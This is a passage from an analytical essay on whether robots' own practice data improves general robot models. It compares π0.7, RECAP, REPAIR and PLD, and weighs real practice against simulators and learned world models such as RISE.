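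The comparison alone doesn't show that pooling experience caused the gain, because π0.7 is also a newer model with more varied data and a short visual memory of up to six earlier frames, taken a second apart. It also learned from the specialists' rollouts. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes this as distilling the experience from RECAP training into the general model.

Ai and colleagues therefore trained two more versions. One was trained without autonomous attempts from policy evaluations, which also removed the specialists' rollouts. The other kept those attempts but had no labels for speed, quality or mistakes. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, most of all in throughput. This is direct evidence that robots' own data can improve a general model, provided the data has these labels.

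In the first of these tests, however, the version without autonomous data had fewer recordings in total, because nothing replaced the ones removed. An equal amount of extra demonstrations might have helped just as much. The test also removed the specialists' rollouts together with ordinary attempts by earlier general models, so it doesn't separate their effects, which would have very different implications.

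In the practice that Amin and colleagues describe, the specialists for these four tasks made about 4,100 attempts, including those with corrections. Even if every attempt had run to its time limit, that would be only about 500 robot-hours, compared with the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations behind π∗0.6. If most of the benefit came from those 500 hours, a small amount of expert practice on exactly the right tasks was enough to produce it. If it came from the rest of the robots' own data, then even routine testing produces useful training data, which companies get at almost no extra cost.

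The training also relied on human judgement. People rated the attempts, marked the mistakes, and corrected the specialists during much of their practice. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can improve from robot experience that nobody has watched.

The specialists had practised all four tasks in the test, so the gain may only be several reliability improvements combined in one model. To show that autonomous data makes the general model better, the version without that data would also have to do worse on tasks the specialists had not practised.

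### Does lower-quality data help?

In another experiment, Ai and colleagues varied the amount and quality of the data. They sorted human recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. They trained one model with labels and one without for each set, making eight in total.

With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Adding the weaker recordings without labels could reduce performance. This supports the explanation of how the labels work, and it matters for autonomous data because much of it is mediocre. But every recording came from a human operator. A policy may fail differently from a person, for instance by repeating the same bad grasp hundreds of times, so the experiment doesn't establish that autonomous data would scale the same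 way.

In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety in the data. They trained one model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. On short tasks that nobody had deliberately demonstrated, the model without the diverse data did much worse than both the other model and the full π0.7.

The autonomous data that robots produce now mostly repeats a few jobs, so the specialists' rollouts are probably among the least useful recordings for learning new tasks. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. If Physical Intelligence can also train on what those robots record, its autonomous data could become much more varied.

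### Tasks that nobody practised

π0.7 can do some things that its training data don't directly show. It folded shirts on a heavy industrial robot with two arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as ten of the company's most experienced operators on their first attempts with the same robot. It also used a different grasp. On the smaller robot that supplied the folding data, people often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the larger robot's gripper straight down, which suits its arms better.

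The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When π0.7 received only the overall instruction, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence then used the spoken instructions from several sessions to train a second network, which gave π0.7 the steps in place of the person. On five tasks, π0.7 did roughly as well with this network as with a human coach.

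Coaching is a serious alternative to both demonstrations and practice because the person only has to talk. It works when the robot can already perform each step and lacks only the sequence, so it would not help a robot that can't grip the basket.

It is unclear how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot pushing an air fryer basket or drawer shut, and related recordings in the open DROID dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that in the DROID footage, an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are really new in such a large dataset, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar parts.

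Ai and colleagues excluded from training all autonomous data collected in their tests of generalisation, including the tests described here. That was the right decision, because otherwise the model could have trained on data from the tasks used to test it. But it means that no robot's practice at loading air fryers contributed to the result, so the success can't show that practice creates new skills.

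Practice on other tasks might still have helped indirectly. For example, data from π∗0.6 folding shirts on the smaller robot may have improved the industrial robot's folding. Ai and colleagues could have checked this by running the industrial robot on the version of π0.7 trained without autonomous data, but they report results for that version only on the four practised tasks.

π0.7 is also less reliable on new tasks. Ai and colleagues write that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They suggest autonomous reinforcement learning as one way to improve this, but leave it to future work.

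### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

π0.7 learns by predicting recorded actions from the images, the instruction and the labels. It has no value function, and it doesn't practise during training. That makes it imitation by the usual definition, even though some of the behaviour it imitates came from reinforcement learning.

RECAP and π0.7 both train a policy to predict labelled actions, so they are less distinct than they look. But RECAP takes its labels from a value function and has robots practise again with each improved policy, whereas π0.7 uses quality labels from people and trains on a fixed pool of data. π0.7 can reproduce the best behaviour in that pool more consistently than the robots that recorded it, but a robot has to practise again to find a much better way to fold.

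So π0.7 mainly stores and combines what reinforcement learning has already found, and the work of finding it still grows with the number of tasks.

Physical Intelligence has a less demanding option, which is to add each model's test attempts to the next model's training data. This is in effect a slow form of reinforcement learning in which people supply the reward. One round took about five months, from π∗0.6 in November 2025 to π0.7 in April 2026. This method might improve performance on a very wide range of tasks at once, because engineers test a general model on many tasks. Showing that it does would require comparing several generations of models trained with and without these attempts.

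### Copying a specialist

A general model can fail to learn a specialist's skill even when it trains only on successful recordings. *Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the method from *RL Token* to train a small specialist for the final stage of a peg assembly. The VLA handled the rest of the task, and together they succeeded every time. After fine-tuning on ten recordings of these successes, the VLA alone succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials.

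They identify two causes. The specialist's movements were jittery, and the VLA copied the jitter along with the useful corrections. The VLA's small errors also compounded, as happens in ordinary imitation, and led it into positions that the ten recordings didn't cover. Ten recordings are very few, and a larger set might have reduced both problems.

REPAIR, their solution, keeps the specialist as a teacher. After some initial training, the VLA controls the robot throughout the task. At each moment of the delicate stage, the specialist proposes several movements without carrying them out, and its critic scores each one. The VLA then trains on all of the proposals, with more weight on those that scored well. If *q*ᵢ is the score of proposal *i*, and *q̄* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the scores, the weight is

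*w*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*), with *z*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)/*σ*,

where *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour the best proposals. With *τ* at 1 and scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the weights are about 72%, 21% and 6%. Random jitter differs from one proposal to the next, so training on several of them tends to smooth it out.

But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between scores. Scores of 0.701, 0.700 and 0.699 can produce the same weights as scores much further apart, so when the proposals are almost equally good, small errors in the critic can determine which one the VLA mostly learns from.

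REPAIR works much like DAgger but uses a trained network instead of a human expert. With 50 practice attempts per task, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials on each of six real tasks, including bagging groceries and putting toys in a drawer. Its movements were also smoother than when the specialists took over. Copying what an expert would do in the learner's own situations evidently works much better than copying a handful of the expert's recordings.

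But each delicate stage first needed its own specialist. *VLA-MOPD* (2026) also needs trained specialists for different tasks, which it merges into one VLA by training on the VLA's own rollouts. Such methods make a collection of skills easier to use, but they don't reduce the practice needed to acquire each skill.

### Equal amounts of human and robot data

None of the results so far compares a robot's own data with the same amount of human data on new tasks. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, mostly in simulation, with a method called PLD ("probe, learn, distill").

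For each task, they freeze the VLA and use reinforcement learning to train a small network that adds a limited correction to each of the VLA's movements. To record training data, they let the VLA start the task alone for a random length of time, then have the network begin correcting it from wherever the robot has ended up. If the gripper has drifted to the wrong side of a bowl, the recording shows how to recover from there. The VLA then trains on the successful recordings by ordinary imitation.

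Xiao and colleagues tested this with π0 on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. They fine-tuned the model on some of the tasks, using the same amount of data from each of three sources, and tested it on all 90. The third source was π0's own successful attempts, without a specialist. Each cell in the table gives the success rate on tasks in the training data, then on the remaining tasks.

| Tasks in the training data | PLD data | Human demonstrations | π0's own successes |
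|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 90 | 94.1% / 24.4% | 79.6% / 21.4% | 52.3% / 5.6% |
| 27 of 90 | 96.8% / 25.9% | 82.9% / 24.0% | 19.8% / 1.5% |
| 54 of 90 | 87.2% / 28.3% | 82.9% / 28.6% | 50.6% / 6.2% |
| 72 of 90 | 86.4% / 26.8% | 80.3% / 25.6% | 42.3% / 3.1% |
| All 90 | 87.1% / – | 81.5% / – | 48.8% / – |

On the trained tasks, the model did better with PLD data, which comes from the robots' own practice, than with human demonstrations in every comparison, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On other tasks, it generalised about equally well from both. PLD data led by at most 3 points and was slightly behind once, and these differences are too small to show which is better.

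On LIBERO, increasing the number of practised tasks from 9 to 72 raised success on unpractised tasks only from 24.4% to 26.8%. With human demonstrations, the rise was slightly larger, from 21.4% to 25.6%. In simulated picking tests by Korniak and colleagues, methods with a critic did transfer better as the number of practised tasks grew, but all of those tasks involved lifting an object. The LIBERO results are much less encouraging for a general model. Even the 24.4% may partly reflect adjustment to the simulator, because π0 had learned mainly from real robots and could not handle such benchmarks without fine-tuning.

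The last column shows that autonomous data is not enough on its own. π0's own successes were also collected autonomously, but training on them gave poor results on familiar tasks and worse results on new ones. The data has to contain better behavior than the model already produces, and in PLD, that behavior came from reinforcement learning.

The model trained on human data did better on long tasks. Xiao and colleagues trained versions of π0 on the 90 tasks, gave each version one human demonstration of each of ten longer tasks, and tested it on those. The version trained on PLD data outperformed the one trained on π0's own successes but did worse than the one trained on human demonstrations. Long tasks combine skills, so success on them is arguably closer to what a general model needs than success on another short task.

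They also ran a small test on a real arm, comparing policies trained on three sources of data, with 200 recordings from each. All three policies inserted a peg in 30 out of 30 trials. When picking up a cube, the policy trained on PLD data again succeeded in all 30 trials, the one trained on recordings from a specialist that had learned without π0's guidance succeeded in 16, and the one trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 10. The two weaker policies often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and only the PLD recordings showed how to recover from this.

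The difference is large, but it came from covering the right situations. People could have recorded the same recovery if they had known the policy would get stuck in that corner. The advantage of PLD is that nobody had to predict this, because π0 got stuck there on its own and the specialist then recovered.

Comparing equal amounts of data also leaves out most of the robot's work, because it counts only what the specialists recorded after they had finished practicing. In simulation, Xiao and colleagues trained specialists for up to 250,000 steps. On a robot taking 20 steps a second, that would be about three and a half hours of practice per task, or 250 hours for 72 tasks. On the real arm, each specialist needed up to two hours of practice. If people had spent the same time demonstrating, they would have produced a larger dataset, and human data might have given better results than robot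 data on new tasks.

### The missing experiment

To test the general-model claim properly, a company would have to compare demonstrations with robots' own data using equal robot time. It could start with one general model and choose 100 tasks. One version of the model would train on an additional 1,000 hours of teleoperated demonstrations of those tasks. Another would train on data from 1,000 hours of the robots' own attempts, with all failures and practice time counted toward the total. A third would get neither. The company would then test all three on tasks outside the 100. Repeating this with 250 and 4,000 hours would show whether any advantage grows with the amount of data.

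The testing is affordable. If the models succeed about 70% of the time on new tasks, as π0.7 roughly does, around 1,250 trials per model would give a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. At two minutes per trial, that is about 42 robot-hours per model. The trials would have to cover many different tasks, because a lead on one or two could easily come from the company's choice of tasks. Training large models several times would probably cost more than the tests.

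A smaller experiment would need no new training. Physical Intelligence already has a version of π0.7 trained without autonomous data, and could try it on the air fryer, the industrial robot and the other tests of generalisation. If it did as well as the full model, the autonomous data would have contributed little beyond the practised tasks. If it did worse, the autonomous data would have helped with tasks that no robot had practised, though extra demonstrations might have helped as much.

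If equal hours of autonomous data and teleoperation improved the model equally in the full experiment, autonomous data would be the better choice because it takes less human work. A thousand hours of teleoperation take at least a thousand hours of human work, while a thousand hours of autonomous attempts would take about 220 hours of resetting and judging, at the rate estimated for phone packing. Robots' own data could therefore be somewhat worse per hour and still improve a general model more for each hour of human work, as long as it helps with new tasks at all.

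## Could simulation or learned world models supply the practice instead?

When real robots practise, people usually have to reset the scenes and judge the attempts. In a simulator, a program does both. For this reason, some researchers who agree that robots need reinforcement learning think it shouldn't be done on real robots.

Two kinds of software could stand in for the real robot. A physics simulator uses objects' shapes, weights and friction to calculate how they move. A learned world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would show if it made a given movement.

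Vedder argues for practice in a physics simulator. In the approach he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", engineers rebuild a real scene in a conventional simulator, the policy practises there, and the improved policy goes back to the real robot. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win, and thinks people can't keep correcting robots through every new task until the robots become reliable. He also co-wrote the π0.7 paper, so he has worked with real robot experience himself.

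### Resets and copies

When a language model practises mathematics, Vedder writes, it starts from its instructions, the problem, and any files it needs, such as a textbook. A computer can copy this starting point exactly and run eight attempts from it at once, which makes the attempts easy to grade. If three of the eight succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. This needs no value function, because the average already shows how hard the problem was.

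No two attempts at folding a real shirt start from the same creases, so a success may come from an easy start rather than good folding. This is one reason RECAP has to learn a value function. Each arm also has to make its attempts one after another. A simulator lets robots, like language models, repeat a task from the same start and make many attempts in parallel. It can save the scene just before a grasp and try a hundred different grasps from there. Physics is only part of the computation, though, and Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* notes that the speed of resets, observations and reward calculations often limits training.

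Vedder also expects practice to fix a fault in imitation. He writes that chat models trained only by imitation treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence for their next answer, because they had only observed text and never had to find out what caused what. A robot could similarly learn to close its gripper whenever the arm pauses, because the people demonstrating the task paused before grasping. With practice, the robot would be penalised for closing its gripper on air. This is a good argument for practice, but it applies equally to practice on real robots.

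### Walking already works

Simulated practice has had its clearest success in teaching legged robots to move. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that the robotics company Figure used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a humanoid to walk. Figure gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours, and the policy then worked on the real robot "with no tweaks or changes". Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin describes similar success with four-legged robots.

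These policies had to overcome the sim-to-real gap, the mismatch between what a simulator predicts and what happens. The Stanford notes write it as the difference between

*x*_sim = *f*_sim(*x*, *u*, *e*) and *x*_real = *f*_real(*x*, *u*),

where *x* is the current state, *u* is the command, and *e* stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass and friction.

Because of this mismatch, practice can favour actions that work in the simulator but fail on the real robot. Suppose short steps keep a robot upright 95% of the time on any floor, while long steps do so 99% of the time on carpet and 60% of the time on polished tile. If the simulator contains only carpet, practice will favour long steps, and the robot will often fall on tile. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings between attempts. If half the simulated floors are tile, long steps average about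 80% and practice favours short ones, but the robot then takes short steps on carpet too, where long steps work better.

Slides from Stanford (2026) describe a way to avoid that caution. A teacher policy practises with access to almost everything the simulator stores, including friction and terrain. A student policy then learns from the teacher, using only its recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. A slip shows up in those readings, so the student can shorten its steps on tile and lengthen them on carpet.

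### Why objects are harder than legs

In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview recorded after the release of π∗0.6, two Physical Intelligence researchers explain why this success hadn't carried over to handling objects. Karol Hausman says that the biggest part of the walking problem is modelling the robot's own body, which engineers have to do only once. In manipulation, the hard part is how the world responds, so they would have to model every object and every task.

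Tobi Springenberg describes a shipment of cardboard at the chocolate-box factory that was badly perforated, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes put two on the table at once. With real practice and corrections, the robot learned to move the extra sheet back. It would probably never have practised this in a simulator, even one with better physics, because the person writing the simulator would not have known to include stuck sheets.

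Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real data, including simulators, human video and hand-held grippers, should supplement it and not replace it. All of them rely on people to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot. Behaviour carries over only where the two respond alike and the network does not distinguish between them. A more capable network is better at telling them apart, so it may learn one way of acting in simulation and another in reality. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by giving the network coarser images, but this also removes details that help it generalise.

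One reader replied that tennis players learn mostly from drills before they face strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. Another suggested that simulations might improve faster than networks learn to recognise them. The hand-held recordings described earlier partly support both sides. With the same recordings, Xiaomi's largest network succeeded more often than its smaller ones, so a better ability to tell people from robots evidently didn't cancel the benefit. But every version also trained on real-robot data, as Levine recommends.

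### How to rebuild a scene

The labour involved used to be a strong objection to simulation, because engineers built each scene and each test of success by hand. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses coding agents for this work, which are language models that write and run programs.

The agent starts with a video of a real robot, such as one closing a drawer, and writes an instruction for the task. One vision program outlines each object and another estimates how far away it is. The agent picks matching shapes from a library, places them in the scene, and sets their mass, friction and range of movement. It then writes one program that performs the task and another that computes the reward by checking the final positions.

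A separate agent compares the result with the video, resets the scene and replays the solution. It also looks for ways to pass the check without doing the task, such as pushing one object through another. Scenes that fail go back for revision. The process produced 10,807 tasks, while most earlier benchmarks had tens or hundreds. That greatly weakens the objection about labour. But the agent can only compare a scene with the video, which doesn't show how heavy a drawer is or how much it sticks.

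World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a closer check. The company records the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds them as a simulation. In a box-packing task, it sent the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots, without corrections, and the objects' movements closely matched. This is a demanding test because a small early mismatch would normally grow. But it covers only the movements in that sequence, and a practising policy will try others. To prepare the policy for variation, World Labs produces thousands of versions of the task with different appearances, clutter, physics and camera positions.

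World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on several kinds of real robot and ran for hours. It also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on real robots. These results are the most direct challenge to Hausman's view that simulated practice hadn't worked well for manipulation. The policies still depended on real recordings, since World Labs used some to build the simulations.

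Other gains made in simulation have carried over only partly to real arms. In the drawer-opening test by Luo and colleagues, about two-thirds of the gain from practice with the simulator's true outcomes carried over. *VLaRL* measured gains on a real arm, but they could have been due to chance.

The 10,807 scenes have not yet produced comparable evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues used them to collect about 17,000 recordings of GPT-6 Astra controlling simulated robots, then trained a smaller open model to imitate the recordings. The smaller model's success rate on 500 new simulated tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. They tested it on a real arm with only one task, and it successfully drew a logo on a whiteboard. The scenes are ready for reinforcement learning, but this experiment used only imitation.

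### Contact, cloth and liquids

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 11 general models on the same 500 tasks, with the models controlling the robots by writing programs. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 85.8% of the time, but handling cloth remained difficult. The four strongest models scored only 28% to 41% on cloth tasks. The top two of those four beat the other two by 35 to 38 points on assembly, tool use and pick-and-place, but by only 3 points on cloth.

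About 80% of the four models' failures came after the robot had touched the object. In one attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra left a lid 6 millimetres off-centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees, when the task allowed 2 millimetres and 4 degrees. In the camera image, this looked almost the same as a success. In another task, three models pressed a button beyond its 3.5 millimetres of travel, with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, because they had no force sensor to signal when to stop.

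All of this happened inside the simulator, so it shows that contact and cloth are hard to control even when simulated and real physics don't have to match. A real robot adds the sim-to-real gap. If the tolerance is 2 millimetres and the simulated lid is 2 millimetres too wide, the robot could learn to put the lid in the wrong place. *Fifty Failures a Day* contrasts a simulated towel, a mesh of triangles governed by simple equations, with real terry cloth, which bunches, clings and may be damp.

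Liquids and powders are also hard to simulate, because a simulator has to approximate a huge number of moving particles. Making espresso involves both. Springenberg recalls that the coffee robot at first pressed the grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. People had to correct only about 30 to 50 attempts to make it gentler. To discover and fix that problem in a simulator, engineers would first have needed a good model of how ground coffee resists pressure.

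### Practising in predicted video

A world model learns from recordings how cloth tends to look when a robot moves it, so it doesn't need equations for cloth. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to train a two-armed robot to sort bricks from a moving conveyor, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it up, and close a box.

Yang and colleagues' world model has two parts. The first is a dynamics model, which takes recent camera images and a proposed action chunk and generates the images that should follow. They started with an existing video generator and trained it on large robot datasets. Each training batch contained many different movements from only a few tasks, so the network had to learn the effects of the movements. They then fine-tuned the model on recordings of the target task.

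Speed matters here. The generator produces 25 sets of images in less than two seconds, while Cosmos, a more elaborate model from Nvidia, takes more than ten minutes. On one machine, 10,000 such predictions would take the generator under six hours and Cosmos more than 69 days.

The second part is a value function, built on π0.5. It first learns to estimate progress from elapsed time, as the progress models described earlier do. It then also learns from successes and failures by temporal-difference learning, which trains the value of each moment towards

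*r* + *γV*(next moment),

where *r* is +1 at the end of a success, −1 at the end of a failure and 0 at every other step, and *γ* slightly discounts the future. A failure therefore first lowers the value of the moment just before it, then of the moments leading up to that one.

Practice starts from a real recorded image. The policy proposes a chunk of *H* actions, the dynamics model predicts the next *H* images, and the value function grades them:

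*A* = (1/*H*) Σ *V*(predicted image) − *V*(current image).

Suppose the robot is closing the backpack and the current value is 0.40. If the predicted images show the zip moving smoothly and have an average value of 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. If they show the gripper slipping and have an average value of 0.37, the advantage is −0.03. The policy then trains on the actions with their grades as labels, much as in RECAP. The program can use the last predicted images as the start of one more chunk, but it stops after that because errors in generated video accumulate.

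The policy therefore practises only short movements in the world model, never a whole task. Each movement starts from a situation close to one that real robots have recorded, and the value function estimates its long-term effects. In the earlier coffee example, a bad grip on the portafilter caused trouble only much later. Practice in the world model could discourage that grip only if the value function had already learned from real failures to give it a low score.

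Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies on the real robot.

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| π0.5 with human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| π0.5 with PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| RECAP, rebuilt on π0.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

These are large gains, and the backpack result is especially interesting because physics simulators handle soft materials badly. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per task. If so, RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and RECAP in 30, a difference far too large to be chance. RECAP used the same recordings, so RISE's advantage didn't come from extra real data. The individual percentages are less certain, since the full version of RISE scored 85% on brick sorting in these tests but 70% in a separate set.

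Those separate tests also isolate the effect of the world model. Without practice in it, the policy sorted the bricks successfully 35% of the time. Trying new movements from recorded situations raised this to 40%. Continuing from the predicted situations raised it to 70%, so most of the benefit came from practising in situations that weren't in the recordings.

### Fewer attempts on the real robot

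Simulated practice is attractive because reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, try to reduce that number instead. In their system, RAX, a coding agent controls the robot, looks at what happened, and rewrites its program. The agent improves by building up a collection of working programs and notes, without changes to the language model. If something unexpected happens while a program is running, the program returns control to the agent.

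In simulation, the programs' success at plugging in a charger rose from 26% after four practice attempts to 94% after eight, according to Sina's *机器人的o1时刻来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. On real robots, the agent learned tasks such as wiping a stain and using an air fryer with less than two hours of exploration and no demonstrations.

One of these tasks was to insert a peg with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres. A transparent board made the depth camera's measurements unreliable, so the agent touched the table and the board with the arm and used the force readings to work out their height. Someone rebuilding this scene from camera images would have had the same problem without being able to touch anything.

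If agents can learn many tasks this quickly, the time real practice takes becomes a weaker argument for simulators. But unlike the methods that improve VLAs, RAX trains no policy, so its results don't show that pooled experience would improve a general model. It also replaces robot time with computing time. The agent needed about 72 minutes of computation for its first success with the air fryer, although the finished program needed only 18 seconds. Simulation and real practice can also be combined. Huang and colleagues mention SimEX, a system that develops skills in a simulated reconstruction of the robot's workspace and then makes a few attempts on the real robot.

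### What simulated practice needs from real robots

RISE depended heavily on real recordings even after its world model was finished. In one test, Yang and colleagues varied the share of recorded data in the policy's training and measured how often the robot sorted bricks successfully. The success rate was 5% with 10% recorded data, 50% with 60%, and 30% with 90%. It probably fell at 90% because the policy had too little freedom to find better movements.

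Failures were an important part of those recordings. RISE's success on the bricks fell from 70% to 35% without temporal-difference learning, the step that taught the value function from failed attempts. Demonstrations alone would contain few failures, so a company that wants to train this kind of world model has to let robots act on their own first and sometimes fail.

Yang and colleagues also warn that their model can predict physically impossible events in rare situations. This matters because rare situations cause many of the failures that remain once a robot is fairly reliable. For example, two stuck sheets of cardboard might merge into one in the predicted video if the recordings never showed them being separated. But once a real robot in the factory has run into a problem a few times, engineers can add it to a simulator or to the world model's training data, and the policy can then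 get most of its practice in simulation, with thousands of repetitions.

This division of labour saves money only if the computation costs less than the robot time it replaces. For each new task, RISE's world model took about four days to train on eight processors, or roughly 770 processor-hours, on top of a week of general training on 16 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $2,300 per task. If an hour of real practice costs $12, including a few minutes of human work, the same money would buy about 190 hours. The 600 attempts that made π∗0.6 faster at folding T-shirts and shorts took at most 33 hours. A world model is therefore most likely to be worth its cost where real attempts are slow to reset, risky or limited by a shortage of robots. Yang and colleagues gave RISE and RECAP equal amounts of real data, so their results don't show which would do better if the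 cost of the world model were spent on more practice for RECAP.
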